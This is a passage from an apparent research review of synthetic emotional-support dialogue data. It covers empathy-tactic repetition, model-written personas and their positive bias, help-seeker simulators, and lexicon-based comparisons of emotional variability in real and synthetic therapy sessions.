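| Human supporters | 20.6 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B, plain prompt | 75.0 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
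| Qwen3 4B, prompt listing tactics already used | 73.2 | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.40 |
| Trained for quality only | 205.0 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained for quality and novelty (MINT) | 169.6 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained for quality and many tactics per turn | 196.9 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |

Training for quality alone made the model more repetitive, and the smaller model changed in the same way, from 0.51 to 0.65. This may be the paper's most useful result for anyone producing synthetic dialogue, because a developer who keeps only the best-rated replies, or trains on them, may be selecting for repetition without noticing. Several rounds of preference training could increase the repetition further.

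MINT cut the larger model's repetition by about a quarter and raised its empathy score. It also raised the smaller model's empathy score, from 3.60 to 4.54, but left its repetition at 0.51, so the gain in variety was seen in only one model. Zhan and colleagues also tried listing in the prompt the tactics that earlier turns had used and asking for different ones. This lowered repetition to 0.40 in both models, a reduction at least as large as MINT's, but improved empathy much less. Developers who generate data by prompting could use this method without training anything.

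Rewarding the model for using many tactics in each turn backfired. It learned to use nearly all ten every time, so it repeated itself constantly and talked about itself a great deal.

MINT may also have replaced one habit with another. The judge scored each turn for how far it encouraged the person to say more, and the score rose from 1.64 to 4.86 out of 5, so almost every reply must have invited the person to continue. Training for quality alone raised the score to 4.85, so the new habit probably comes from the quality score.

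The empathy scores depend on the judge's instructions, which included the maxim "Validate First, Solve Later". The judge also marked supporters down for talking about their own experience. It therefore favoured the opening of the standard sequence and penalized what most of the Reddit writers did. The judge agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but the experts were applying the same criteria. Zhan and colleagues note as a further limitation that the models never held a conversation of their own. The models wrote each reply as a continuation of what a human supporter had said, so nobody knows whether the variety would last once a model had to follow its own earlier turns.

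### Whether a well-liked sequence is good support

This sequence may not be a problem. People in distress often want to feel understood before they hear advice, and a doctor who greets every patient in the same way isn't doing anything wrong. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up an effective set of behaviours from human writing, and they describe their results as a factual account rather than a criticism. People can apparently learn to express empathy from models, too. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, participants practised with a model partner, and independent raters judged that the resulting changes made their messages more empathic.

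This is a good defence of the sequence as a single reply, but a weaker one for conversations and weaker still for datasets. The raters in Study 1 each read four to eight replies to posts by different strangers, so they had no reason to tire of the formula. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare it to a cliché that a reader notices only after several encounters. A training set can contain tens of thousands of conversations, and however good the standard reply is, a model trained on little else has no examples of what to do when that reply fails.

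There is some direct evidence that users mind the repetition. In the 69 SENSE-7 conversations, people whose chatbot repeated its tactics more were less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). This result is too weak to support Zhan and colleagues' claim that repetition has real consequences. It was the only one of the eight correlations they tested that reached significance, so it could easily be due to chance. All four correlations between repetition and satisfaction were negative, which slightly supports their view, but a conversation that was going badly for other reasons could also have led the model to repeat itself.

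Research on badly timed validation suggests the same thing. Pang and colleagues cite studies in which empathic remarks seemed insincere when they came too often, and robots that kept saying "I understand" without suitable pauses lost rapport with their users. *Paralinguistic Emotion-Aware Validation Timing Detection in Japanese Empathetic Spoken Dialogue* (2026) also notes the opposite risk, that a system that validates too rarely will fail to support people who need it.

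Pang and colleagues also built EmoValidBench, a benchmark that takes moments already labelled as calling for validation and tests how well a model provides it. Human raters did not show the usual preference for models. They gave the original human replies 5.71 for how validated they would make someone feel, compared with 5.47 for GPT-4.1 nano and 5.33 for Llama 3.1 8B. The differences are modest, the raters often disagreed, and both models are small. Still, the human replies in this test were all examples of validation, whereas the human writers in most other comparisons were free to respond in other ways. Some of the models' usual advantage may therefore come from validating more often rather than better.

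Deciding when to validate proved harder. Pang and colleagues trained a separate detector for this and combined it with GPT-4.1 nano. When this system chose to validate, its choice matched the labels 64% of the time, compared with 53% to 56% for versions in which GPT-4.1 nano decided alone. But it missed almost half of the moments that called for validation, so its added restraint would have left many people without an acknowledgement they wanted.

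People are also generous with validation. The human judges' scores imply that they wanted it after about two thirds of the 200 test utterances, although only half were labeled as needing it.

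## Generated personas and simulated help-seekers

Developers who want varied synthetic conversations usually start by varying the people in them. They collect thousands of personas, many of them written by models, and put a different one in each prompt. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) describes this as an increasingly common way to address the shortage of mental-health data.

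A persona specifies some facts about a person, and the model fills in the rest. If a profile specifies only that a man is 54, drives a bus and lost his wife in the spring, the model still has to fill in whether he is tearful, sarcastic or annoyed by the offer of help. Personas widen the emotional range only if the model fills in such details differently for different people. The evidence suggests that personas add variety compared with using none. But model-written profiles tend to be pleasant, and even a detailed profile often has little effect on how the simulated person behaves.

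### What a model adds to a census entry

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six open models to generate about a million personas of US residents. They compared four levels of persona, with more model-written content at each level:

- Meta personas give a person's age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data. No language model contributes to them.
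- Objective tabular personas add measurable attributes such as income, education and occupation, which a model picks from fixed lists.
- Subjective tabular personas add attributes that the model fills in freely, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- Descriptive personas are free-form portraits that the model writes from the census attributes.

Li and colleagues scored the profiles with TextBlob, a program that rates a text's polarity from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and its subjectivity from 0 (factual) to 1 (personal or opinionated). Both scores rose as the model wrote a larger share of each profile, and the free-form portraits were clearly the most positive. The paper shows these scores only in a chart, without exact figures. A word cloud of the Florida portraits featured "love", "proud", "family" and "community" but no words for hardship, even though the prompt had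 asked for realistic, diverse and unbiased personas.

Some of this rise was bound to happen. A census entry contains almost no emotional words, so nearly any description would score as more subjective. It would probably score as more positive too, because people use more pleasant words than unpleasant ones. Li and colleagues didn't compare the portraits with people's descriptions of themselves, so their result shows that models add mostly pleasant material, but not that models write more cheerfully than people do. The lack of hardship is more suspicious, since any large population includes people with debts, illnesses and grudges, but a word cloud is a crude way to look for signs of hardship.

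The extra material also changed the opinions models expressed when answering questions as these personas. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the profiles and cast the votes. The census-only personas came closest to the real result, while the Democrats won every state when the model used the free-form portraits. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted toward the Democrats.

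Li and colleagues measured the error with an alignment score of 1 − W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real results. In a two-way vote, W is the gap between the simulated and real shares, so a simulated 70% against a real 50% would score 0.8. The bias persisted when one model wrote the profiles and another voted. Personas with more model-written content also tended to prefer an expensive green car to a cheap ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right instead.

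Li and colleagues suggest that the positive, emotional profiles helped to cause the skewed opinions, but they didn't test this by changing the sentiment alone. The votes also have a simpler explanation. The model fills in political affiliation, and a profile that names a party largely determines how the simulated person votes. The opinion results are therefore only indirect evidence about emotional tone, though they show that details a model invents for a profile can affect what the simulated person says afterwards.

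### Human and persona answers in Bangladesh

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compared personas with people. A sociologist wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh, including some about the country's war of independence, coups and communal violence. People answered as members of groups they identified with, such as women, Buddhists or supporters of a particular party. Seven models answered the same questions as a member of each group.

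The researchers scored the answers with labMT, a list of words rated for happiness from 1 to 9. The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's 5.60. The models used "harmony", "freedom" and "support" more often, and "violence", "corruption" and "failure" less often. Some of the gap may come from formal political vocabulary, because "rights" and "liberation" also count as happy words. But it's hard to discuss coups and communal violence accurately without unpleasant words.

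Each persona in this study was a single label in the prompt, so the positive slant doesn't depend on a long model-written profile.

Raters also found the human answers more credible and easier to empathize with. On a seven-point scale, the human answers averaged 5.46 for empathy and 6.21 for credibility, compared with 4.51 and 4.90 for xAI's Grok 3. This is compatible with the usual finding that raters prefer model-written empathy, because raters in those studies judged how supportive a reply was, while these raters judged the persona behind the answers.

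### Which traits survive in conversation

A cheerful profile might still produce a convincing help-seeker if the conversation preserved the person's other traits. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *From Personas to Talks*, tested whether traits were preserved, using 1,000 short descriptions from a public collection, such as one of a fearless athlete who performs dangerous stunts. A model added an age, a job and statements about personality to each description, then filled in a personality questionnaire as that person. It then wrote a support conversation with the person as the help-seeker. The researchers extracted a new profile from the conversation and had the model fill in the questionnaire again. They ran this procedure with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

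The questionnaire measures six traits. Scores for four of them (honesty-humility, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness) had similar distributions before and after the conversation. Emotionality rose and extraversion fell. On this questionnaire, emotionality roughly means anxiety, fearfulness and a need for support. Wu and colleagues point out that a rise is to be expected in someone asking for help.

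Similar distributions don't prove that each persona kept its traits. If the athlete became timid and a timid clerk became fearless, the distribution would stay the same. A model also supplied both sets of answers, so the test may have missed changes that a human reader would notice.

Wu and colleagues also generated conversations without personas and plotted the help-seekers' personality scores. These scores clustered tightly, while scores from conversations with personas were more spread out. This is good evidence that personas add some variety, but the plot doesn't show whether they add as much as real help-seekers would.

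### More reassurance and less self-disclosure

Personas changed the supporter's behaviour too, even though the profiles described only the help-seeker. Wu and colleagues had models continue real conversations from ESConv, with and without scores for the help-seeker's personality and communication style. These are the shares of seven support strategies in the continuations:

| Strategy | GPT-4o mini, no traits | GPT-4o mini, with traits | Claude 3.5 Haiku, no traits | Claude 3.5 Haiku, with traits |
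|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 16.5% | 27.2% | 27.3% | 33.1% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 21.1% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 19.3% |
| Suggestions | 14.3% | 16.9% | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Reflection of feelings | 11.3% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 21.2% |
| Restatement | 10.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-disclosure | 10.6% | 2.6% | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| Information | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 4.5% |

Llama's use of reassurance and self-disclosure changed in the same directions, but by much less than GPT-4o mini's.

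Wu and colleagues consider the change an improvement, because the supporters explored problems with more questions and offered more comfort. It looks less desirable if the aim is variety, because GPT-4o mini's three most common strategies made up 74% of the total with traits and 52% without. A developer who added personas to make the help-seekers more varied could therefore end up with more uniform supporters. Adding the traits also moved GPT-4o mini's mix of strategies further from that of the human supporters in ESConv (15.4% reassurance and 9.3% self-disclosure).

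Ten students compared the quality of 50 pairs of conversations and only slightly preferred the versions with persona traits, choosing them in 39% of judgements and the versions without traits in 34%, with the rest tied. Wu and colleagues say the versions with traits performed better, but they report no significance test, and a gap this small could be due to chance.

The one pair of conversations printed in full is about a lonely student who feels left out. In both versions, the supporter says this feeling is normal and suggests activities, and the student ends by thanking the supporter.

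### A simulator trained on difficult help-seekers

In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (January 2026), Heo, Jin and Jo trained a help-seeker simulator on 11,066 Reddit conversations, deliberately keeping blunt, aggressive and very short messages.

Each help-seeker's profile consists of a summary of the problem and nine features. Six are psychological: coping strategy, style of speech, resistance, engagement, self-disclosure, and the proportions of positive, neutral and negative reactions to the supporter. The other three are message length, swearing and the number of turns. One published profile describes an applicant rejected by medical schools who is highly engaged, highly resistant, upset and prone to swearing, and who reacts negatively to everything the supporter says.

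Heo and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the Reddit conversations. A profile in a prompt tends to lose influence as the conversation grows longer, so they then added four small sets of extra weights, called experts, and a router that mixes them according to the profile. In each layer of the model:

output = W·x + Σᵢ αᵢ·Δᵢ(x)

Here x is the layer's input, W is the fine-tuned model's fixed weights, and Δᵢ(x) is the adjustment from expert i. The four values of α add up to 1. The router calculates them from the profile once per conversation. An extra term in the training objective pushes profiles with different features towards different mixtures. After training, one expert mostly handled withdrawn, evasive people, and another distressed people who resisted help.

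To test whether this was necessary, the researchers gave ordinary models the same kind of profile in a prompt and scored how well the resulting conversations showed the specified features. A perfect score is 1, and rare feature values count as much as common ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.32, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.43, and Llama scored 0.26 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Reddit raised Llama's score to 0.52, and adding the experts raised it to 0.55.

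Most of the improvement came from training on real conversations. The help-seekers simulated by GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini all showed the same level of engagement, whatever the profile specified. The test favours the trained simulator somewhat, because its training conversations came from the same source as the test profiles and were labelled by the same tagging system. Still, the result suggests that describing people in more detail is not enough to produce variety.

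### How the supporter models' scores changed

Heo and colleagues used the simulator to test seven supporters: GPT-5 mini, an ordinary Llama 3 8B, and five versions of that model fine-tuned on different support datasets. Each talked to 300 simulated help-seekers, and GPT-4o mini scored the conversations from 1 to 5. For comparison, the same supporters also talked to help-seekers from four older simulators. One of these, ESC-Judge, simply prompts GPT-4o with a profile.

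| Supporter | Comforting, ESC-Judge | Comforting, new simulator | Suggestions, ESC-Judge | Suggestions, new simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.98 | 4.48 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 4.91 | 4.30 | 4.00 | 3.30 |
| Llama trained on ExTES | 4.87 | 4.11 | 3.80 | 3.21 |
| Llama trained on Psych8k | 4.69 | 3.80 | 4.03 | 3.57 |
| Llama trained on CounselChat | 4.45 | 3.58 | 3.99 | 3.53 |
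| Llama trained on PsyInsight | 4.32 | 3.02 | 3.05 | 1.98 |
| Llama trained on ESConv | 4.27 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 2.30 |

Every supporter did worse with the new help-seekers, and the ranking changed. GPT-5 mini fell from first to fifth for suggestions, although its overall score fell only from 5.00 to 4.85. In the low-scoring conversations, supporters kept apologizing to people who resisted and kept questioning people who gave short answers. Cooperative help-seekers would rarely expose these narrow habits.

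The model trained on ExTES, which ChatGPT wrote, did better than the one trained on ESConv, which people wrote. But it did no better than the ordinary Llama model, so the result doesn't support using synthetic training data.

Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the conversations to check whether the automatic judge was giving supporters lower scores simply because a help-seeker was rude. Their ratings for the quality of suggestions dropped by 1.58 points, compared with 1.07 for the judge's.

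Shorter conversations may also explain part of the drop. The new simulator can end a conversation after four or five turns if the profile specifies a short one, whereas the older simulators continue until the speakers say goodbye or reach the 20-turn limit. A supporter with fewer turns has fewer chances to offer anything useful. Heo and colleagues don't separate this effect from the effect of resistance.

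### Cheerful personas and anxious help-seekers

These findings seem to conflict. The personas in Li and colleagues' study and the answers in Prama and colleagues' study lean positive, but simulated help-seekers lean towards distress. Gong and colleagues found an excess of self-doubt, fear and anxiety, and Wu and colleagues found a rise in emotionality.

The rise in emotionality is weak evidence of a conflict. Wu and colleagues compared each simulated help-seeker with the same persona outside the conversation, and almost anyone is more anxious when asking for help. Only a comparison with human help-seekers, such as the one Gong and colleagues made, can show that the distress is excessive.

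Heo and colleagues scored the help-seekers' side of each conversation with VADER, a word-based measure of sentiment that runs from −1 to 1. The four older simulators averaged between 0.61 and 0.96, which is strongly positive, and the new one averaged −0.06. On this measure, most simulated help-seekers sounded cheerful too.

The most likely reason is that VADER and emotion labels measure different things. A help-seeker might write, "I'm scared I'll let everyone down, but thank you, that really helps, and I hope I can try it." A person labelling emotions would probably choose fear, but VADER gives the message a positive score because it counts "thank", "helps" and "hope" as positive. So simulated help-seekers can be too anxious about their lives and too pleasant to the supporter at the same time.

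Length also affects these scores. VADER adds up the word ratings in a text and converts the total, s, to s/√(s² + 15). A text with a total of 4 scores 0.72, and one three times as long in the same tone scores 0.95. Long, polite messages move a conversation's score towards 1, so some of the gap between the simulators may be due to wordiness. Heo and colleagues give no VADER score for the real Reddit users, so the size of the older simulators' bias is unknown.

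### Whether models fill gaps with the typical case

The model may fill in whatever a profile leaves open with what is most typical of the role, which could explain both tendencies. A typical American in a short portrait is proud of their family and active in the community, and a typical client in a counselling dialogue is anxious, self-doubting and grateful for advice.

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of such a habit, though for demographic details rather than emotions. The researchers gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to invent a persona to match each set. The answers contained no information about race or religion, yet 99% of GPT-4o's personas were white and 85% were agnostic. Only 0.1% were politically conservative. The default gender differed between models, with women making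 up 91% of GPT-3.5's personas but 26% of GPT-4o's.

The default also depended on the cue. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and nonconformity, the share of non-binary people among GPT-4o's personas rose from 29% to 89%. One stereotype had replaced another, with little variety in either case. If emotions work the same way, the word "client" in a prompt could have a similar effect. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* cites a more relevant finding, that models assigned a nationality disproportionately attribute certain emotions to it.

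*Synonymix* (2026) generated life stories with different events, but several contained the same stock details, a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor". Verbalized sampling, a method of drawing less probable answers from a model, produced unusual stories with the same stylistic habits.

Even so, nobody has shown that this habit causes both emotional tendencies. Developers also train chat models to be agreeable, which could explain the pleasant personas and the grateful help-seekers, but wouldn't so easily explain the excess anxiety. The typical-case explanation fits all three, but almost any bias can be described as a stereotype after it has been observed.

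None of these studies ran a fair test, which would have one model write people in several roles, such as neighbour, client and angry customer, and compare each group with real people in that role. If the explanation is right, each group should be less varied than its human counterpart, whichever way its average is skewed.

### Personas based on real people

If models fill gaps in a profile with typical cases, developers could write more detailed profiles. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*. They found that as profiles became more detailed and realistic, the simulated personalities became more stable and easier to tell apart, and their changes with age came closer to the pattern in human surveys.

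This appears to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that more detail made simulated opinions less accurate. But the two studies measured different things, and Bai and colleagues treat detail and realism as a single improvement. Detail that a model invents may make a simulated person more consistent without making the simulated population more realistic. Neither study tested emotional tone in conversation.

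*Synthia* (2025) instead builds personas from real users' posts on an open social network. The paper tests how diverse the personas are and how well their opinions match social surveys, so the method's effect on emotional register is unknown. Using real posts also brings back the privacy problem that led developers to synthetic data. Heo and colleagues masked personal information in the Reddit conversations, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

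## Emotional movement in real and synthetic therapy sessions

Two studies have used a word lexicon to compare how speakers' emotional language changes during synthetic therapy conversations and in transcripts of human ones. In both, the synthetic speakers varied less between calm and excited language. The results differed for pleasantness. The help-seekers in CACTUS moved between pleasant and unpleasant language slightly more than human clients did, while those in a set of chats from a 2026 study moved far less.

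### One client with three attitudes

The older study, *Feel the Difference?*, took its synthetic sessions from CACTUS, the scripted dataset in which Lee and colleagues gave each client a positive (36%), neutral (34%) or negative (30%) attitude. The instructions for negative clients list resistance, sarcasm, hopelessness and changing the subject to avoid the real issue.

Lee and colleagues print all three versions of a session with one client, Margaret, a 54-year-old researcher who has just started a job at Google and thinks her colleagues see her as a nerd. The positive Margaret arrives "a bit nervous but also hopeful". The negative Margaret doubts that therapy will change anything and asks what happens if the exercise makes things worse, but she is never sarcastic and never changes the subject. All three versions end with Margaret agreeing to start a conversation with a colleague and report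 back, the experiment called for in the printed plan. Her attitude affects how readily she agrees, but has little effect on the course of the session.

### Seventy-six sessions from public video

The real sessions in *Feel the Difference?* come from RealCBT, a set of 76 CBT sessions that the researchers assembled from YouTube, Vimeo and similar sites. Each video had to show one counsellor and one client, last at least three minutes, and contain little narration or music. The researchers transcribed the speech with software and corrected the transcripts by hand. The sessions average 16 minutes and about 2,500 words.

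Many of these sessions are probably demonstrations, made to show a technique working, rather than real therapy. The search terms included "CBT role play" and "CBT case study". The researchers checked view counts and channel owners for signs of professional work, but labelled only each client's problem, gender and attitude, not whether the client was a patient or an actor. Sixteen minutes is also short for counselling, which Lee and colleagues say typically lasts 30 to 60 minutes.

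RealCBT may well contain less emotion than private therapy does, because people who let strangers watch their therapy on YouTube are unlikely to be the angriest or most ashamed clients. The clients' attitudes are consistent with this. Three language models, deciding by majority vote, labelled 69 of the 76 clients as positive about the session and two as negative. RealCBT could also contain more emotion than private therapy in places, if actors exaggerate.

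The comparison used 58 of the human sessions, covering the three most common problems: anxiety (25), self-esteem (19) and relationships (14). The researchers drew ten separate sets of 58 sessions from CACTUS with the same mix of problems and compared each set with the human sessions. They didn't match the clients' attitudes. Of the 58 human clients, 54 were classed as having a positive attitude, compared with about a third of clients in CACTUS as a whole. Some differences between the human and synthetic clients may therefore come from the attitudes that Lee and colleagues assigned to the synthetic ones.

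### From words to a curve

The method, called utterance emotion dynamics, was earlier used to study novels, tweets and film dialogue. It uses a lexicon that rates over 55,000 English terms for valence, arousal and dominance, each from −1 to 1. A program averages the ratings in a ten-word window that moves through the text one word at a time, producing a curve for each scale. The researchers calculated separate curves for the supporter, the help-seeker and the whole dialogue.

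Suppose that only three words in the invented sentence "The interview was awful but my sister was kind to me when we got home" have valence ratings: "awful" (−0.9), "sister" (0.3) and "kind" (0.9). The first four windows contain all three words and average 0.1. The fifth starts at "but", so "awful" drops out and the average rises to 0.6. The curve has moved by a quarter of the full scale, although the speaker's feelings haven't changed in the space of one word.

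The study summarizes each curve with several measures, of which three matter most here:

- **Variability** is the standard deviation of the window averages, which shows how widely they spread around the speaker's own mean.
- **Rise rate** is how quickly and strongly the curve moves away from the speaker's usual level.
- **Recovery rate** is how quickly it returns.

These measures mostly pick up small movements. A typical departure from the usual level lasted about four emotion words, roughly the length of a phrase or sentence. The variability measure can't distinguish a slow shift from despair to hope over a quarter of an hour from a habit of mixing pleasant and unpleasant words in every sentence, because both would raise it.

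### Flatter supporters and livelier help-seekers

This table gives each speaker's average variability and, where the paper reports it, how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant.

| Speaker and scale | RealCBT | CACTUS | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogue, valence | 0.145 | 0.148 | 7 of 10 significant |
| Whole dialogue, arousal | 0.116 | 0.104 | Significant, r = 0.84 |
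| Whole dialogue, dominance | 0.113 | 0.115 | 5 of 10 significant |
| Supporter, valence | 0.147 | 0.129 | 10 of 10 significant, r = 0.42 |
| Supporter, arousal | 0.115 | 0.100 | 10 of 10 significant, r = 0.41 |
| Supporter, dominance | 0.112 | 0.110 | Not consistently significant |
| Help-seeker, valence | 0.131 | 0.152 | 1 of 10 significant |
| Help-seeker, arousal | 0.111 | 0.101 | 6 of 10 significant |
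| Help-seeker, dominance | 0.105 | 0.104 | None significant |

The effect size r comes from a test that ranks all the sessions by variability. For groups of this size, an r of about 0.41 means that a randomly chosen human supporter varies more than a randomly chosen synthetic one about 74% of the time (chance would be 50%), so the two groups differ clearly but overlap a lot.

By the same calculation, the r of 0.84 for arousal in whole dialogues would mean that about 99% of the time, the human session varies more than the synthetic one. This is hard to reconcile with the averages, which differ by less than the supporters' averages do. Pooling both speakers gives longer texts and steadier scores, which might separate the groups more cleanly, but the figure could also be a misprint. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because it is the same in all three arousal rows.

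The results for valence are more mixed. Human supporters varied more than synthetic ones, but human help-seekers varied less, and the averages over whole dialogues are almost equal. It is puzzling that the help-seekers' gap in valence, the largest in the table, was significant in only one comparison, while the tiny gap for whole dialogues was significant in seven. Perhaps individual help-seekers differed so much that the average gap is unreliable, or the two counts may be swapped in the paper.

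The paper's general conclusion is that real sessions show more emotional variability. This holds for arousal and for supporters, but not for the valence of what help-seekers say.

Synthetic dialogues also had a higher mean valence than human ones (0.276 versus 0.233). The difference came from the supporters, who averaged 0.307 in synthetic dialogues and 0.230 in human ones (r = 0.36). Help-seekers averaged 0.234 in both. The paper's text nevertheless reports a significant difference in help-seekers' valence in nine of the ten comparisons. "Valence" may be a mistake for "dominance" there, since average dominance did differ between synthetic and human help-seekers (0.066 versus 0.035).

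Synthetic speakers in both roles also used slightly more excited language on average, with mean arousal of about −0.03, compared with −0.08 for human supporters and −0.10 for human help-seekers. But their arousal varied less than that of human speakers, and a developer who checked only the average would miss this narrowing.

### Quick swings in the help-seeker's language

Human and synthetic supporters had similar rise and recovery rates. The help-seekers differed, particularly in valence, where the recovery rate was 0.037 for synthetic help-seekers and 0.030 for human ones. This difference was significant in all ten comparisons (r = 0.40). The rise rates were 0.035 and 0.032 respectively, and the difference was significant in six of ten comparisons.

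*Feel the Difference?* interprets the faster recovery as stronger emotion regulation, possibly because a model smooths out volatile feelings when it writes. But smoothing should make valence vary less, and the synthetic help-seekers' valence varied more. A simpler explanation is that the model often puts an unpleasant word and a pleasant one close together, as in the positive Margaret's "nervous but also hopeful". A ten-word window registers this as a drop and a quick recovery, although a reader would recognise one mixed and fairly stable mood. This explanation would also fit the finding that simulated help-seekers can be anxious about their lives and pleasant to the supporter at the same time. Nobody has tested it, which would require reading the passages where the curve moves most.

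The researchers also compared whole curves by lining up each human curve with a synthetic one and calculating their correlation, which would be 1 if both rose and fell together. The average correlations were close to zero, from 0.01 to 0.06 for supporters and from 0.00 to 0.02 for help-seekers. The researchers take this as evidence that the model doesn't reproduce the emotional course of real therapy.

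A low correlation is weak evidence for that, because pairs of human sessions didn't match well either. A woman afraid of flying and a man with a jealous wife have no reason to cheer up at the same point in their sessions, and the curves are so jumpy that they would hide a shared course even if there were one. Pairs of synthetic sessions were slightly more alike than pairs of human ones, which is more relevant and would be a faint sign of homogenization across the dataset.

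Variability, by contrast, describes movement within one session, so it can't reveal homogenization across a dataset. A thousand sessions could each vary widely and still all follow the same course. The researchers find it notable that human sessions varied more even though the ten synthetic samples together contained ten times as many sessions, but adding sessions doesn't make any one of them more varied.

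### Speech, text and missing context

RealCBT contains transcribed speech and CACTUS contains written text, which could produce differences unrelated to emotion. Speakers hesitate and repeat themselves, as a client in one published example does when she says she needs to work "on my. On my studies". Such words take up space in a window but seldom carry much emotion. If the program skips unrated words, a window of hesitant speech contains fewer ratings, so its average varies more.

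This would raise variability for human speakers on every scale, so it could explain some of the supporters' greater variability. It can't explain all the results, because human help-seekers varied less in valence and about the same in dominance. A comparison with typed human counselling, or with transcripts edited to remove the hesitations, would show how much of the difference in arousal comes from speech.

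The lexicon also scores words regardless of what the speaker is doing with them, as the paper's examples of dominance show. One human counsellor interrupts a client with "Let me stop you right there" and asks about the worst that could happen if he lost his next match. The paper lists this passage as low-dominance, probably because "lose" and "worst" have low ratings. Its high-dominance example is a synthetic counsellor's invitation to "explore and challenge these beliefs together", which the researchers describe as sharing control with the client.

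Therapy is hard to score with such a method. A counsellor who asks about failure and shame is doing the job well, but those words make the counsellor's language score as unpleasant and powerless. A counsellor who avoids the subject and offers praise scores high on valence. Part of the synthetic supporters' higher valence may therefore come from naming painful things less often. That would be a difference in register, though the score makes it look like a difference in mood.

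### Many different words, little emotional movement

In the newer study, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) asked how much someone could infer about a person from one chat about their mental health. They needed to know each person's details in advance, so they had language models write 240 conversations.

Each conversation began with a profile from a US national health survey. The sample had 80 profiles each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person, and GPT-5.4 played a general-purpose chatbot that couldn't see the profile. Claude's instructions, prepared with help from a licensed psychotherapist, were to write casually and briefly, keep personal details private, and let its mood shift, sometimes opening up and sometimes pulling back. The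 simulated person sent an average of 12 messages per conversation.

The human comparison came from HOPE, a collection of publicly available counselling transcripts. The percentages in the paper imply that it contributed 212 sessions. Wang and colleagues compared only what the help-seekers said, so their results say nothing about supporters. These are the main differences, with effect sizes on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the two groups don't overlap:

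| Measure | Higher in | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Different words as a share of all words | Synthetic chats | 0.63 |
| Words shared by successive turns | Synthetic chats | 0.60 |
| Average turn length | Synthetic chats | 0.35 |
| Hedges such as "maybe" and "I guess" | Synthetic chats | 0.72 |
| Volatility of arousal | Human sessions | 0.92 |
| Volatility of dominance | Human sessions | 0.89 |
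| Mean valence | Human sessions | 0.43 |

Volatility is how much a speaker's average score changes between turns. An effect of 0.92 for arousal means that a randomly chosen human help-seeker is more volatile than a randomly chosen synthetic one 96% of the time. For valence, Wang and colleagues used a different statistic, Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two groups' averages by the typical spread within the groups. The human sessions were 2.09 standard deviations more volatile in valence, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

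A conversation can vary in wording while its mood stays the same, because people can express one mood in many different words. Someone might write "I'm drained", then "work is a slog", then "evenings feel heavy too". The three messages share no words, so a vocabulary count makes them look varied, but their tone is the same. A dataset in which nobody's mood changes could therefore pass a check that counts distinct words.

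The vocabulary result is less reliable. The share of different words in a text falls as the text gets longer, because common words such as "I", "the" and "and" recur. Wang and colleagues didn't adjust for this, so if the counselling sessions were longer than the chats, human clients would seem to have a less varied vocabulary even if they didn't. Successive synthetic turns also overlapped more, so the synthetic help-seekers were probably not more varied in every sense.

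### How much of the gap comes from turn length

Turn length also affects volatility, because each turn's score is an average over its rated words, and averages of fewer words vary more. For words chosen at random, the spread of the averages shrinks with the square root of the number of words. A speaker with two rated words per turn would therefore look twice as volatile as one with eight, even if both drew on the same vocabulary.

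The synthetic turns were longer on average, and human clients in counselling often say little more than "yeah" or "terrible" between longer answers. A one-word turn can push the score to an extreme, and the next long answer pulls it back towards the middle. This could explain part of the gap in volatility, but it is unclear whether it explains most of it, because Wang and colleagues report no comparison of turns with equal numbers of rated words. *Feel the Difference?* avoids this problem by using fixed-length windows, and it found much smaller differences between help-seekers.

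The paper also defines volatility in two ways, as the standard deviation of the turn scores and as the average change from one turn to the next. These measures can differ, since a speaker who grew steadily happier through a session would have a high standard deviation but only small changes between turns.

Another difficulty is that the human clients were talking to a counsellor, while the synthetic ones were typing to a chatbot. Real people may be less expressive too when they type to a machine. The prompt also encouraged restraint by describing Claude as "not performing distress" and suggesting phrases such as "it's fine". But it called for shifts of mood as well, and these barely appear in the scores. Wang and colleagues connect their result with a finding by De Duro, Improta and Stella that the simulated patients in CounseLLMe, a 2025 set of therapy dialogues, expressed too little anger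 and sadness midway through the conversation.

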